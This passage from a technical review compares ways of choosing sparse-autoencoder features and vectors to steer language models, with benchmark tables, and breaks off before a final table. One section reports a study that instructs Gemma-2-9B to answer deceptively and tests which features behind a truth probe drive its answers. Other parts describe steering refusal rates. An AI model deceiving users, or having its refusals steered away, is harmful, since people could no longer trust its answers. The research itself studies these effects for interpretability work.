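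They also define an input score, which needs no intervention. They take the tokens that most strongly activate the feature and measure what share of them are also among its 20 promoted tokens. A feature with a high input score mostly detects something in the text, while one with a high output score mostly influences what the model writes next. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, features from the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and features from the last third tended to show the reverse.

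Few features scored high on both. One that did had "contact" as its top token, and steering with it made the model write repeatedly about lenses. Arad and colleagues suspect that such features steer less well because they tend to produce words that often appear next to their top token instead of the token itself.

Two examples show the difference between the types. A feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it at moderate strength did nothing useful, and at high strength the model repeated "school". A hair feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at the right strength led the model to describe a girl with messy hair.

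Arad and colleagues tested randomly chosen features and measured success by counting each feature's 20 tokens in 20-token continuations. The count rose from 0.5–0.6 per text without a filter to 1.1–1.4 when they kept only features with an output score above 0.9. Random subsets of the same size gave no gain. The comparison is partly circular because the output score and the success measure use the same list of tokens.

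Their run of AxBench is a better test because a judge compares the text with a separately written concept label. They steered Gemma-2-9B with the SAE feature paired with each concept and varied the minimum output score:

| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| At least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| At least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
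| At least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues' filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31 compared with their own unfiltered run. The two- to threefold improvement they describe compares their best results with AxBench's published SAE scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Their unfiltered run also beat those scores, perhaps because they sampled new instructions and because a model judge's ratings vary.

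AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, so filtering out a feature also drops its concept. The remaining average covers only concepts whose features respond, while the published scores for other methods cover all the concepts. This makes it hard to say how close filtered SAEs come to those methods, but they are clearly well behind prompting, with about half its score.

### Labels that people wrote

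AxBench's concept labels came from a language model that looked at what each feature fires on, so a poor score can mean a bad feature or a bad label. Jørgensen and Hansen replaced those labels with ones that people had written. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and treated each SAE feature as a classifier. A feature predicts a tag if it fires on more than some share of the post's tokens. With TP, FP and FN for the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, the match between feature and tag is

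match = 2TP / (2TP + κFP + FN), with κ = ((1 − π₀)/π₀) × (π/(1 − π))

where π is the share of posts with the tag and π₀ is fixed at 0.001. If a tag appears on 1% of posts, κ is about 10, so a false positive costs ten times as much as a miss. Without κ, common and rare tags would have scores on different scales. Jørgensen and Hansen then discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs in each forum.

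They steered Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32, and chose the strength for each pair by repeated cross-validation. On several forums, the features scored about as well on AxBench as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model's parameters. The features scored lower than prompting. Much of that gap came from fluency and instruction-following, since their concept ratings nearly matched prompting's.

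The comparison with LoRA somewhat favors the SAEs. LoRA's score is the published result on AxBench's own concepts, while the SAE scores come from the topics that best matched a feature. Prompting did better on these topics than on AxBench's usual ones, so they were probably easier. However, the judge missed some successes. For example, it gave 0 for the concept when a feature for Spain led the model to write its code comments in Spanish.

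The output score mattered little. Removing it reduced steering performance only modestly, and features chosen by the match alone steered better than random ones even with the original labels. Jørgensen and Hansen found this surprising, since a correlation with a tag doesn't guarantee any effect on the output. This may be because topics are an easy case, where the model often uses the same direction to recognise a topic and to write about it, which isn't true of a feature that fires on the word "primary". Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well with its SAEs, so the method failed on that model.

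### Predicting which features will steer

*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether interpretable features are reliably good at steering, which would let researchers skip the tests. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B, using five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe a feature from examples and predict which new texts would activate it, and they measured steering with AxBench scores on 100 concepts per SAE.

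Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. τ is the share of SAE pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest (τ = 0.54) among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token, and disappeared in those with several hundred. The study compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the more interpretable features within one SAE steer better.

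Wang and colleagues also proposed a filter that needs no list of promoted tokens. It amplifies one feature and measures the change in −log p, where p is the probability of the model's most likely next token. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the change is −0.47. They ranked features by the absolute size of this change, because steering may work at either extreme. The AxBench scores were:

| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
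|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The new filter beat the output score by 41%, 37% and 13%. Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.5%, but they calculated it by subtracting the output score's percentage gain over no selection from the new filter's. They also tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best, which may inflate the result.

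With the selected features, τ fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. Part of the original link may therefore have come from features that barely affect the output, which are more common in some SAEs than in others.

Predicting a feature's effect from the decoder's geometry takes less compute, since it requires no model runs. *Look Before You Steer* tested this approach on refusal. For each feature, Khan, Channawar and colleagues found the smallest strength that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points, and compared it with the average cosine similarity between the feature's direction and its 50 nearest neighbours. Features more similar to their neighbours tended to need less strength. On Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, the rank correlation was −0.546 across 73 features, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. It ranged from −0.29 to −0.51 at two layers of Gemma-2-2B and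 was about −0.2 on Llama-3.1-8B.

In one setting on Gemma-2-2B, they compared this geometric measure with a direct test, the change in refusal rate at a steering strength of 1. The direct test had a correlation of −0.339 with the required strength, compared with −0.435 for the geometric measure. The effect of weak steering is apparently a poor guide to the effect of strong steering. The keyword classifier missed over 40% of refusals, mostly polite ones, which probably weakened all of these correlations.

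The method works only within narrow limits. The correlation disappeared close to the output, at layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, and on Qwen3-8B it disappeared among the features that had any steering effect. The geometry could be used to rank features but not to predict their actual strengths. The study also didn't measure side effects. The neighbours of the easy features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as those of the hard ones, which supports the idea that neighbours help when they promote the same behaviour.

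### Testing the entries of a finished vector

The entries of a hidden state are components too, since (1.4, −0.8) is 1.4 times (1, 0) minus 0.8 times (0, 1). The same tests can therefore show which entries of a finished steering vector do the work. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, did this for refusal on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They compared the steered model with the unsteered one on the same text, at every position where the two would pick different next tokens. The outcome was the difference between the scores of those two tokens, and they averaged gradients over ten strengths from a tenth of the vector to all of it. With s for the vector and g for the average gradient, the estimated effect of the vector at one position is

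α (s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + s_n g_n)

so each entry has its own term. An entry can be large and still contribute nothing, if the later layers ignore it.

Cheng and colleagues used their patching results to set 85–96% of the entries to zero, depending on the model, and kept most of the steering effect. Choosing entries by size seems to work less well. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) kept only the largest 10% or so of the entries in refusal vectors, which retained at most half of the effect. The experiments also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of how entries are chosen.

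Cheng and colleagues also traced how a steering vector's effect travels through the later layers. About 10% of the connections between the model's parts were enough to recover 85% of the effect. On Gemma and Llama, they built three vectors for refusal, one from the mean difference and two by training. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, yet the sets of connections they used overlapped by about 90%, and the connections found for one vector worked for the others. Vectors with quite different entries can thus steer through the same small part of the model. The three vectors also had some of their important entries in common.

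## Regression coefficients and measured effects on the same features

A component's weight in a steering vector should depend on the size and sign of the change in output when the component is added to the hidden state. A regression coefficient instead measures how the output varies with the component across a sample of texts. The two agree only under certain conditions on the model and the texts. If real models don't meet those conditions, weighting by regression coefficients will give some components the wrong sign and others far too much weight.

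Only the claim about the conditions is open to much dispute. Guo and colleagues worked out those conditions and measured how far four models depart from them. The steering strength rescales the whole vector, so coefficients could predict the measured effects very badly and still work as weights, provided they were all wrong by the same factor. Only wrong signs or ratios would therefore count against using them as weights.

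### Directions that the sample never explores

The earlier example of three outputs that agree on every text in the sample is a special case of the construction in Guo and colleagues' proof. Let x₁ be one of the observed hidden states, and let q be a direction along which the observed states do not differ at all. Define

F*(x) = F(x) + q · (x − x₁)

The added term is zero on every observed state, so no observational statistic can distinguish F* from F. But the gradient of F* is everywhere the gradient of F plus q. For an edit whose average is u, the estimated effect under F* therefore equals the effect under F plus u · q. If u has a component outside the directions in which the observed states vary, a suitable choice of q can give the estimated effect any value, positive or negative.

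A smoothness assumption cannot rule out F*, because it limits only curvature, and the added linear term leaves the curvature unchanged. The gradient does distinguish F* from F, because it gives the slope in every direction, including those in which the sample does not vary.

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, nearly all of every edit lay outside the observed variation, with a median share above 99.9% for steering at the last token and above 99% for ablation. This is partly because the groups of prompts were small, and they do not claim that texts in general vary in so few directions. Pooling the groups would cover more directions, but between 63% and 82% of a typical pooled coefficient reflected differences between answers and between prompt lengths, which have little to do with the feature.

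### Three sources of disagreement

A coefficient can differ from the effect even when the edit stays inside the observed variation, and Guo and colleagues give an exact formula for the difference. Suppose a regression predicts the output from one feature's score, d · h, at the last token. For any edit, its prediction ρ is the slope times the average change in the score. The attribution α is the average of Δ(H) · ∇F(H), where H now collects the hidden states at all token positions. Write u for the average edit, g for the average gradient, and p for the change in H that goes along with the same change in the score in the sample. Then

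ρ − α = (ρ − p · g) + (p − u) · g − average of (Δ(H) − u) · (∇F(H) − g)

The part ρ − p · g comes from curvature. It is the difference between the slope of a line fitted across prompts and the model's average local slope, and it is zero if the output is a linear function of H or if H follows a Gaussian distribution that varies in every direction.

The part (p − u) · g is the omitted-variable term from econometrics, which appears when a regression leaves out predictors. Here p is the pattern for the feature's direction, in the sense used earlier for probes. When a feature's score rises in natural text, other things in the hidden states change too, and the score's regression coefficient includes all of their effects. The term is zero if the score is uncorrelated with everything perpendicular to the feature's direction.

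The remaining part is the covariance between the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity to it. This covariance is zero for steering, because the edit never varies, but it can be large when the edit ablates a feature that rarely fires.

Guo and colleagues give one small example for each term. The last column of the table shows the actual average effect of the whole edit.

| Observed states | Output | Edit | Regression predicts | Attribution | Actual effect |
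|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| (X, X), where X varies | x₂ | add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | ablate to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The middle row shows the most worrying case, in which two coordinates always have the same value but the later layers use only the second. A regression on the first coordinate therefore gives a slope of 1, even though adding to the first coordinate alone has no effect. The slope does correctly predict the effect of raising both coordinates together, as natural text does. It is easy to mistake a slope for the effect of changing a single feature when using SAEs, because they can split one concept into several features that tend to fire together, and only some of those features may matter downstream.

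In the last row, the regression is exactly right and the attribution is twice as large as it should be. Ablation moves each state to 0, which is one of the observed states, so the sample already contains the result of the edit. Observational data can be adequate for edits that move from one natural state to another, but removing a single feature while leaving everything else in place seldom produces a natural state.

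A regression on all the entries of H at once would avoid omitted variables, and if H were Gaussian, the regression coefficients would equal the average gradient. But the regression would need more prompts than H has entries, and hidden states built from sparse features are far from Gaussian.

### The size of the gap on four models

To compare regression coefficients with measured effects, Guo and colleagues studied GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with one public sparse autoencoder (SAE) at a middle layer. Their eleven tasks have short, known answers, such as the capital of a country, a person's birthplace, the last letter of a word or the sum of two numbers. They used the log-probability of the correct answer as the output. About 7,000 prompts were used to choose features and another 1,755 to measure effects. They chose features mainly with FDFI, an observational test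 of feature importance that allows for correlations between features, then fitted a one-feature regression for each feature and task.

The table compares the attribution of a unit push with the regression coefficient, then compares the gradient and regression predictions with the measured effect of ablating the feature. Each ablation cell lists the gradient result first and the regression result second.

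| Model | Attribution as a share of the coefficient (median) | Correct sign for ablation | Correlation with ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% / 21% | 0.94 / 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% / 22% | 0.60 / 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% / 17% | 0.57 / −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% / 35% | 0.97 / 0.42 |

Noise in the coefficients explains some of the gap in size, since each group of prompts is small. It doesn't explain all of it, because the median share would have been between 7% and 23% if every coefficient were an unbiased but noisy estimate of the attribution. The evidence is weaker for individual features, and only 227 of the 756 feature-task combinations showed a gap statistically distinguishable from zero.

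The signs and ratios were better in a second experiment, which steered with the ten features that had the largest coefficients for each task. Each feature was pushed in both directions by a quarter of a standard deviation of its score. The attribution had the right sign in all 380 cases, and its median size was almost exactly that of the measured effect. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large. That alone would not make them bad weights, but even after the best possible rescaling within each model, they explained only 28% of the variation in steering effects on Gemma-2-9B and 3% or less on the other three models. The attributions explained more than 99.9%. This close agreement is not very surprising, because the pushes typically changed the answer's probability by less than a tenth of a percent, and a gradient should be accurate for steps that small.

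The regression predicted the sign of ablation effects correctly less than half the time, partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. On GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the chosen features had a non-negligible attribution but never fired at the last token. The regression uses only that token, so it predicted no change for them. Where neither the regression's prediction nor the attribution was negligible, the two had the same sign in 217 of 331 cases, or about two thirds. Fitting the regression to scores averaged over the whole prompt nearly eliminated the problem of missing features that fired at other tokens. However, these regressions still overstated the effects several times over and disagreed with the attribution about the sign in 16% to 54% of cases.

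### Larger pushes and the choice of features

Practical steering uses pushes much larger than a quarter of a standard deviation. Danilov and colleagues and Arad and colleagues, for example, tested multiples of peak activation. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated their test with larger pushes. At a push equal to the feature's largest observed activation, the attribution had the right sign for about 95% of the features that FDFI had chosen, compared with 65% to 83% for the coefficient. At five times that size, the attribution was off by more than half its own value for 65% to 74% of the features FDFI had chosen.

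Rankings are also less accurate. Each score was tested on 28 combinations of model and task to see whether it ranked the feature with the largest steering effect first. Choosing at random would succeed in about 3.3 of the 28.

| Score | Push of 1 standard deviation | 10 standard deviations | 1 maximum activation | 2 maximum activations | 5 maximum activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDFI statistic | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
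| Regression coefficient | 7 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Attribution | 28 | 17 | 18 | 12 | 10 |

In the right-hand column, the gradient has lost most of its advantage over the coefficient. Researchers who want to steer strongly have little reason to trust either.

Two methods reduce the error in gradient-based estimates. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) adds a second-order correction, which accounts for how the gradient changes along the way, and cuts the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) tests a method that needs less compute on a single model. It measures a handful of real interventions and uses them to fit one scale factor for all the attributions, which corrects most of the error in scale. If that result held generally, weights based on the gradient would have roughly the right ratios, since a common factor doesn't change them. The table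 above suggests that it doesn't hold at the largest pushes, where the order of the features also changes.

Guo and colleagues also compared sets of up to ten features by ablating them on prompts that weren't used to select them. In all 28 combinations, the sets chosen by attribution changed the answer's log-probability more than sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or regression coefficient. The coefficient sets had almost no effect, on average at most 3% of the attribution sets' effect, probably because many of their features rarely fire on new prompts.

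Other observational rules did much better. The attribution sets beat those chosen by difference in mean activation in 24 of the 28 combinations, though the two did equally well on Gemma-2-2B. On that model, the effects of the sets chosen by FDFI were larger than those of the attribution sets by 0.21 standard deviations of the log-probability. Averaged over all four models, attribution led FDFI by 0.49, but the uncertainty interval runs from −0.18 to 1.44, so the comparison doesn't show which is better. FDFI averages activations over the prompt and adjusts for correlations between features, which addresses two weaknesses of a one-feature regression at the last token. These set comparisons used only ablation, and they give high scores to any large change in the answer's probability, whether it rises or falls.

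One prompt shows how an observational ranking can mislead. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that FDFI ranks first for this task raises the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the feature it ranks 23rd raises it to 0.403, even though the first ablation moves the hidden states four times as far. The gradient predicted both results closely. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it serves only as an illustration.

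### Taking a truth probe apart

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, asked a similar question about a published probe that separates true statements from false ones. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when judging statements as "True" or "False". They ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE at layer 20 by the absolute dot product of each feature's direction with the probe's direction, and separately by the average absolute gradient of the gap between the scores of "True" and "False".

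The two rankings are weakly related. Twelve features appeared in the top 100 of both lists, where chance would give fewer than one. The shared fraction stayed between 11% and 14% whether the comparison used the top 16 or the top 200, and the rank correlation was only 0.10.

They then ablated groups of features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Ablating features high on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, with the maximum at 54 features. Ablating equally sized groups of features high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. The gap was smaller on statements they had kept out of the ranking, at 12.2% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones. In the five-sample comparison below, each group has 16 features.

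| Features ablated | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features in the top row were selected using only activations and the probe, not the model's output. The procedure learns a mask that reproduces the probe's score from as few features as possible, where each feature contributes its activation times its alignment with the probe. The selected features flipped nearly three times as many answers as the features most aligned with the probe, and more than those chosen with the help of the gradient. This is the best evidence here that observational information can identify features that affect the model's answers.

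This is probably because ablating a feature that hardly fires removes almost nothing, even if the feature is perfectly aligned, so a prediction of an ablation effect has to include the activation. The gradient ranking also leaves out the activation, so its poor performance is weak evidence against attribution. For ablation, Guo and colleagues' attribution multiplies the gradient by minus the activation. The gradient alone predicts the effect of adding a small fixed amount of the feature, which Tiwari and colleagues didn't test. The advantage of including activations may not carry over to steering by addition, which adds the same amount of a feature whether or not it fires.

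In a run with 16 shared features, ablation changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The ablation removed evidence for "True" but did not make the model more honest.

Removing the probe's whole direction from the hidden state flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction does affect behaviour, but the features most closely aligned with it account for only about a third of that effect. How the direction was built may help explain this. Tiwari and colleagues used a probe that regresses the hidden states on the truth label, correcting for whether the statement contains a negation, which makes it closer to a mean difference than to an ordinary classifier.

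The researchers had good reason to avoid logistic regression. Although it classified the training statements with at least 98% accuracy at every penalty they tried, the features with the largest weights changed with the penalty. Of the 30 top features without a penalty, about 23 remained at the top with a light penalty, 18 with a stronger one and 4 with the strongest. Feature weights based on these coefficients therefore depend partly on an arbitrary setting.

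### Explaining the probe in more detail

SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction among its inputs, is sometimes offered as an improvement on raw coefficients. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed trained probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the features of a layer-7 SAE on GPT-2 Small. They computed SHAP scores and two gradient-based scores for each probe. These scores all explain the probe's prediction without using the gradient of the language model, so they remain observational in the terms used here.

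The main test raised each of 116 features in turn at the last token, in proportion to the feature's usual activation, and measured the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". For the linear probe, the size of the SHAP score had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effect, but the signed score had a correlation of −0.05 with the signed effect. The plain probe weights predicted the size of the effect poorly, with a correlation of 0.10, but their signed correlation was 0.41 and remained clearly significant after correction for multiple tests.

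Averaging may explain why the SHAP scores failed to match the signs of the ablation effects. With a linear probe, a feature's SHAP score on one sentence is its weight times the difference between its activation and the average activation in a reference set. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged these scores over 2,000 test sentences, with a reference set of 100 training sentences from the same collection. Each averaged score is therefore the feature's weight times the difference between its mean activations in two samples of the same kind of text, and the sign of that difference is mostly due to chance. They found that scores for individual sentences tracked the direction of ablation effects better than the averages did, which is consistent with this explanation.

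A neural-network probe didn't help much. Its SHAP scores reached a correlation of 0.28 with the size of the steering effect and showed no significant relationship with its direction. The three attribution methods agreed with one another (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) far better than any of them agreed with the interventions. When Xie and Al-Moubayed drew only 20 features at a time, no correlation remained significant after correction across ten draws, so tests this small can easily give results in either direction.

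The correlation of 0.41 for plain weights is some evidence for regression. It may be better than the results of Guo and colleagues because this probe uses all 32,768 features together, so a feature gets less credit for the effects of other features. The correlation is still modest, and it comes from one small model and one task.

### Regression weights in actual steering

The evidence so far is stronger about ablation than about steering. Tiwari and colleagues measured only ablation. Guo and colleagues measured ablation and steering, as did Xie and Al-Moubayed, but in their main steering tests both groups pushed one feature at a time and recorded the scores of a few chosen words.

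Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) also tested both edits in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, using multiple-choice questions and Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. They shortlisted features by their coefficients in regressions that predict the model's errors and confidence. They then discarded features that tracked the prompt format or the answer letters, and kept those whose directions were relevant to the choice between the correct answer and the strongest wrong one. Editing these features over the question or the answer options shifted the model's preference between those two answers by 0.187 on average, only slightly more than the 0.146 for random active features. The edits corrected 0.19% of wrong answers, compared with 0.06% for random features. At the last token, random features had the larger effect, 0.237 against 0.154. For about half the combinations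 of feature and prompt, the effect did not grow steadily with steering strength.

Whole probe directions have worked better than single features, though inconsistently. Liu and colleagues included two baselines without SAEs in their tests of steered text, a probe direction and a mean difference. The success rates are percentages averaged over five seeds.

| Task | Model | Unsteered | Mean difference | Probe |
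|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the supplied context | Llama-2-7B | 38.1 | 63.6 | 65.4 |
| Following the supplied context | Gemma-2-2B | 41.1 | 60.3 | 42.4 |
| Positive sentiment | Llama-2-7B | 38.2 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| Positive sentiment | Gemma-2-2B | 38.5 | 42.5 | 44.8 |
| Avoiding toxic text | Llama-2-7B | 62.8 | 67.9 | 71.4 |
| Avoiding toxic text | Gemma-2-2B | 62.5 | 70.8 | 63.5 |

The probe did slightly better than the mean difference in four of the six cases. In the other two, both on Gemma, it hardly changed the model's behaviour. A coefficient vector can evidently steer well, but it is hard to predict from how it was fitted when it will fail. Steering with the features that CorrSteer selects by correlation likewise works well on some tasks and harms performance on others.

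Sadeghi and Becker's preference for directions near the mean difference does not always hold. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts with conflicting instructions, for example about the output format. The mean difference separated the two sides better than any other direction but steered worst, scoring 0.156 and causing refusals and repetition. The average of four logistic-regression probes, one for each conflict, scored above 0.65 in six of the eight cases at its best strength. A single probe fitted to all the conflicts had a similar direction but did worse, because the conflicts with the largest differences in hidden state dominated its weights.

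A regression can also take into account how changes to the hidden state affect later layers. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) identifies the directions in which this effect is largest and trains the probe to stay within them. In tests on text generated from 16 neutral openings, the constrained probes steered substantially better than ordinary ones, while median classification accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The ordinary probes had put part of their weight on directions that help to classify texts but have little effect on the rest of the model.

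## Predicting the effect of a combination of features

Regressions on ordinary text often predict the effects of steering badly, because ordinary text rarely shows what happens when one direction changes and everything else stays the same. A researcher can avoid this by adding many different vectors to the hidden state, one at a time, recording what each does to the output, and regressing the results on the vectors. The coefficients then describe the effects of adding vectors, and they can be used to predict the effects of untried vectors, including weighted sums of features, as long as the effects of the parts roughly add up.

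### SAE-targeted steering

In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) fitted a regression of this kind to Gemma-2-2B and called the method SAE-targeted steering. They used a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 features to describe the text that the steered model wrote.

To measure what a vector does, they add it at layer 12 while the model writes continuations of a short opening such as "Last night". They run the finished texts back through the model up to layer 12, encode the hidden states, and average each feature's activation over all texts and positions. Subtracting the same averages for unsteered text leaves a list y with one entry per feature:

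y = (average activations on steered text) − (average activations on unsteered text)

When Chalnev and colleagues measured the SAE's own features this way, with 896 continuations of 32 tokens per feature, some features mainly affected other features. Feature 12904 fires on a month that follows a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with its decoder direction makes the model write the digits of years. Apart from one feature that fires on 45% of tokens and has no clear meaning, the largest increases were in features for the number two, for the space before a number and for the last digit of a year. They call this example "cherry-picked", but the effect makes sense because a year usually follows a day and a month. Similarly, steering with a feature that fires on "say" increased a feature that fires on "hello".

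They then measured 50,000 vectors, which they took from the decoder of a larger SAE trained at the same layer. They gave each vector whatever strength raised the model's prediction loss by 0.5. With each vector x scaled to length 1, they chose the matrix M and the offset b that minimise the squared error of

ŷ = xM + b

M has 2,304 rows, one for each entry of this model's hidden state, and one column for each feature. The predicted rise in feature j is the dot product of x with column M_j, plus the offset b_j.

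This design removes two of the problems with observational regression. The experimenters choose what to add, so the rest of the hidden state doesn't vary systematically with x, and the coefficients don't absorb its effects. There are also 50,000 vectors for estimating the 2,305 coefficients that predict each feature. But if each vector took 896 continuations of 32 tokens, the model would have to generate 1.4 billion tokens. The resulting map would also hold for only one layer of one model.

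Predicting side effects from a feature's properties alone would take much less compute. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tested this on 300 features in each of four models, using properties such as decoder geometry and which features fire together. The properties predicted side effects, but which ones were useful differed from model to model.

### Turning the map into a steering vector

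To steer towards feature j, Chalnev and colleagues use

s = M_j / ‖M_j‖ − Mb / ‖Mb‖

and scale the result to length 1. Among all vectors of a given length, the one that points along M_j has the largest predicted effect on feature j. The second term deals with the offset b, which is the effect that the regression predicts for every vector whatever its direction. Most entries of b are near zero. The large ones belong to features that fire very often, including several that respond to the start of a text and one that responds to repeated patterns. Mb is the direction whose predicted effects overlap most with b for its length, so subtracting it pushes against the changes that steering tends to cause in general.

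A more obvious method is to set the wanted effect to 1 for feature j and 0 for all the others, then solve for the x that comes closest to producing it. The pseudoinverse of M gives this least-squares solution. Chalnev and colleagues found that this method did worse than their formula on all nine of their test topics.

Raising one feature while holding a similar one fixed can make steering much weaker. Suppose the hidden state has two entries and the columns of M for "wedding" and "marriage" are (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1). A vector of length 1 along the wedding column raises "wedding" by 1 and "marriage" by 0.9. Raising "wedding" by 1 while leaving "marriage" unchanged requires the vector (1, −9). Scaled to length 1, that vector raises "wedding" by only 0.11 and points almost entirely in a direction that has little to do with weddings. A text about weddings should raise the marriage feature anyway.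 When Chalnev and colleagues steered with a real wedding feature, its largest effect was on a feature for wedding invitations.

The pseudoinverse multiplies M_j by the inverse of MMᵀ, much as the Fisher discriminant multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the within-group covariance. Both enlarge the components in directions where the data vary little, and errors in M probably matter most there.

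Chalnev and colleagues give another reason why M_j works without the correction. A vector that disturbs many features reaches the allowed increase in loss at a low strength, so its measured effect on any one feature is small. If two vectors each raise the target feature by 0.1 per unit of strength, but the loss limit allows a strength of 60 for one and 20 for the other, their measured effects are 6 and 2. The regression therefore already favours directions that raise the target feature more for the same increase in loss.

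### Scores on nine topics

For the main test, the model continued the words "I think" for 32 tokens, 256 times for each topic and strength. GPT-4o mini rated how well the text fitted the topic and how coherent it was. The score is the product of the two ratings, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The table gives the best score over all strengths.

| Topic | Mean difference | Single feature | SAE-targeted steering | Pseudoinverse |
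|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Christianity | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Conspiracy | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| French | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| London | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Love | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Praise | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Wanting to die | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Weddings | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

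SAE-targeted steering was best on seven topics and tied with the mean difference on conspiracy. Two thirds of its average lead over the mean difference comes from London and weddings. On the other seven topics, it averaged 0.31 and the mean difference 0.25. It also scored highest on Gemma-2-9B, at 0.34 against 0.25 for the mean difference and 0.22 for the single feature, but there the mean difference was best on four topics.

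Part of this method's lead may come from how the judge scores text. Coherence first rose from 0.64 to about 0.71 as the steering strength increased. Steering with −Mb alone caused the same rise, and random vectors didn't. Chalnev and colleagues suspect that subtracting Mb suppresses features of incoherent text. They also noticed that it filled the continuations with proper nouns, which the judge may have scored as better writing.

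The method can target only features in the measuring SAE. For other features, Chalnev and colleagues computed the rotation that best aligns the SAE's decoder directions with the columns of M. They can then apply this rotation to the decoder direction of a feature from any SAE trained on the same layer. On the same nine topics, the rotated directions averaged 0.31, so they keep most of the benefit without measuring the feature itself.

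### Feature-guided activation additions

A single feature often describes a concept poorly. The SAE for Gemma-2-9B had no feature that fired only on London, so Chalnev and colleagues combined three by hand, for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom. Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) choose the features automatically in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*. Morise describes their method as combining two types, those that learn a single map for all targets and those that compute weights for each target from labelled examples.

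Soo and colleagues start from sentences that show the behaviour and sentences that don't, about ten of each in the examples they print. They compute the difference in mean activation Δz for every feature and set it to zero for features that fire on more than 1% of tokens or fire most strongly on the start-of-text token. Then they keep the few largest differences and put them through the fitted map. Apart from the subtraction of Mb, the vector is

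v ∝ sum over the kept features of Δz_j M_j

This is the same sum that keeps the largest differences in mean activation, except that it uses the column M_j instead of the decoder direction d_j. The weights still come from observed activations, but the components come from interventions. For example, a month feature with a large Δz would contribute the direction that makes the model write about months, rather than its decoder direction, which makes the model write years.

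Soo and colleagues reran the nine topics with 100 continuations each and obtained these averages:

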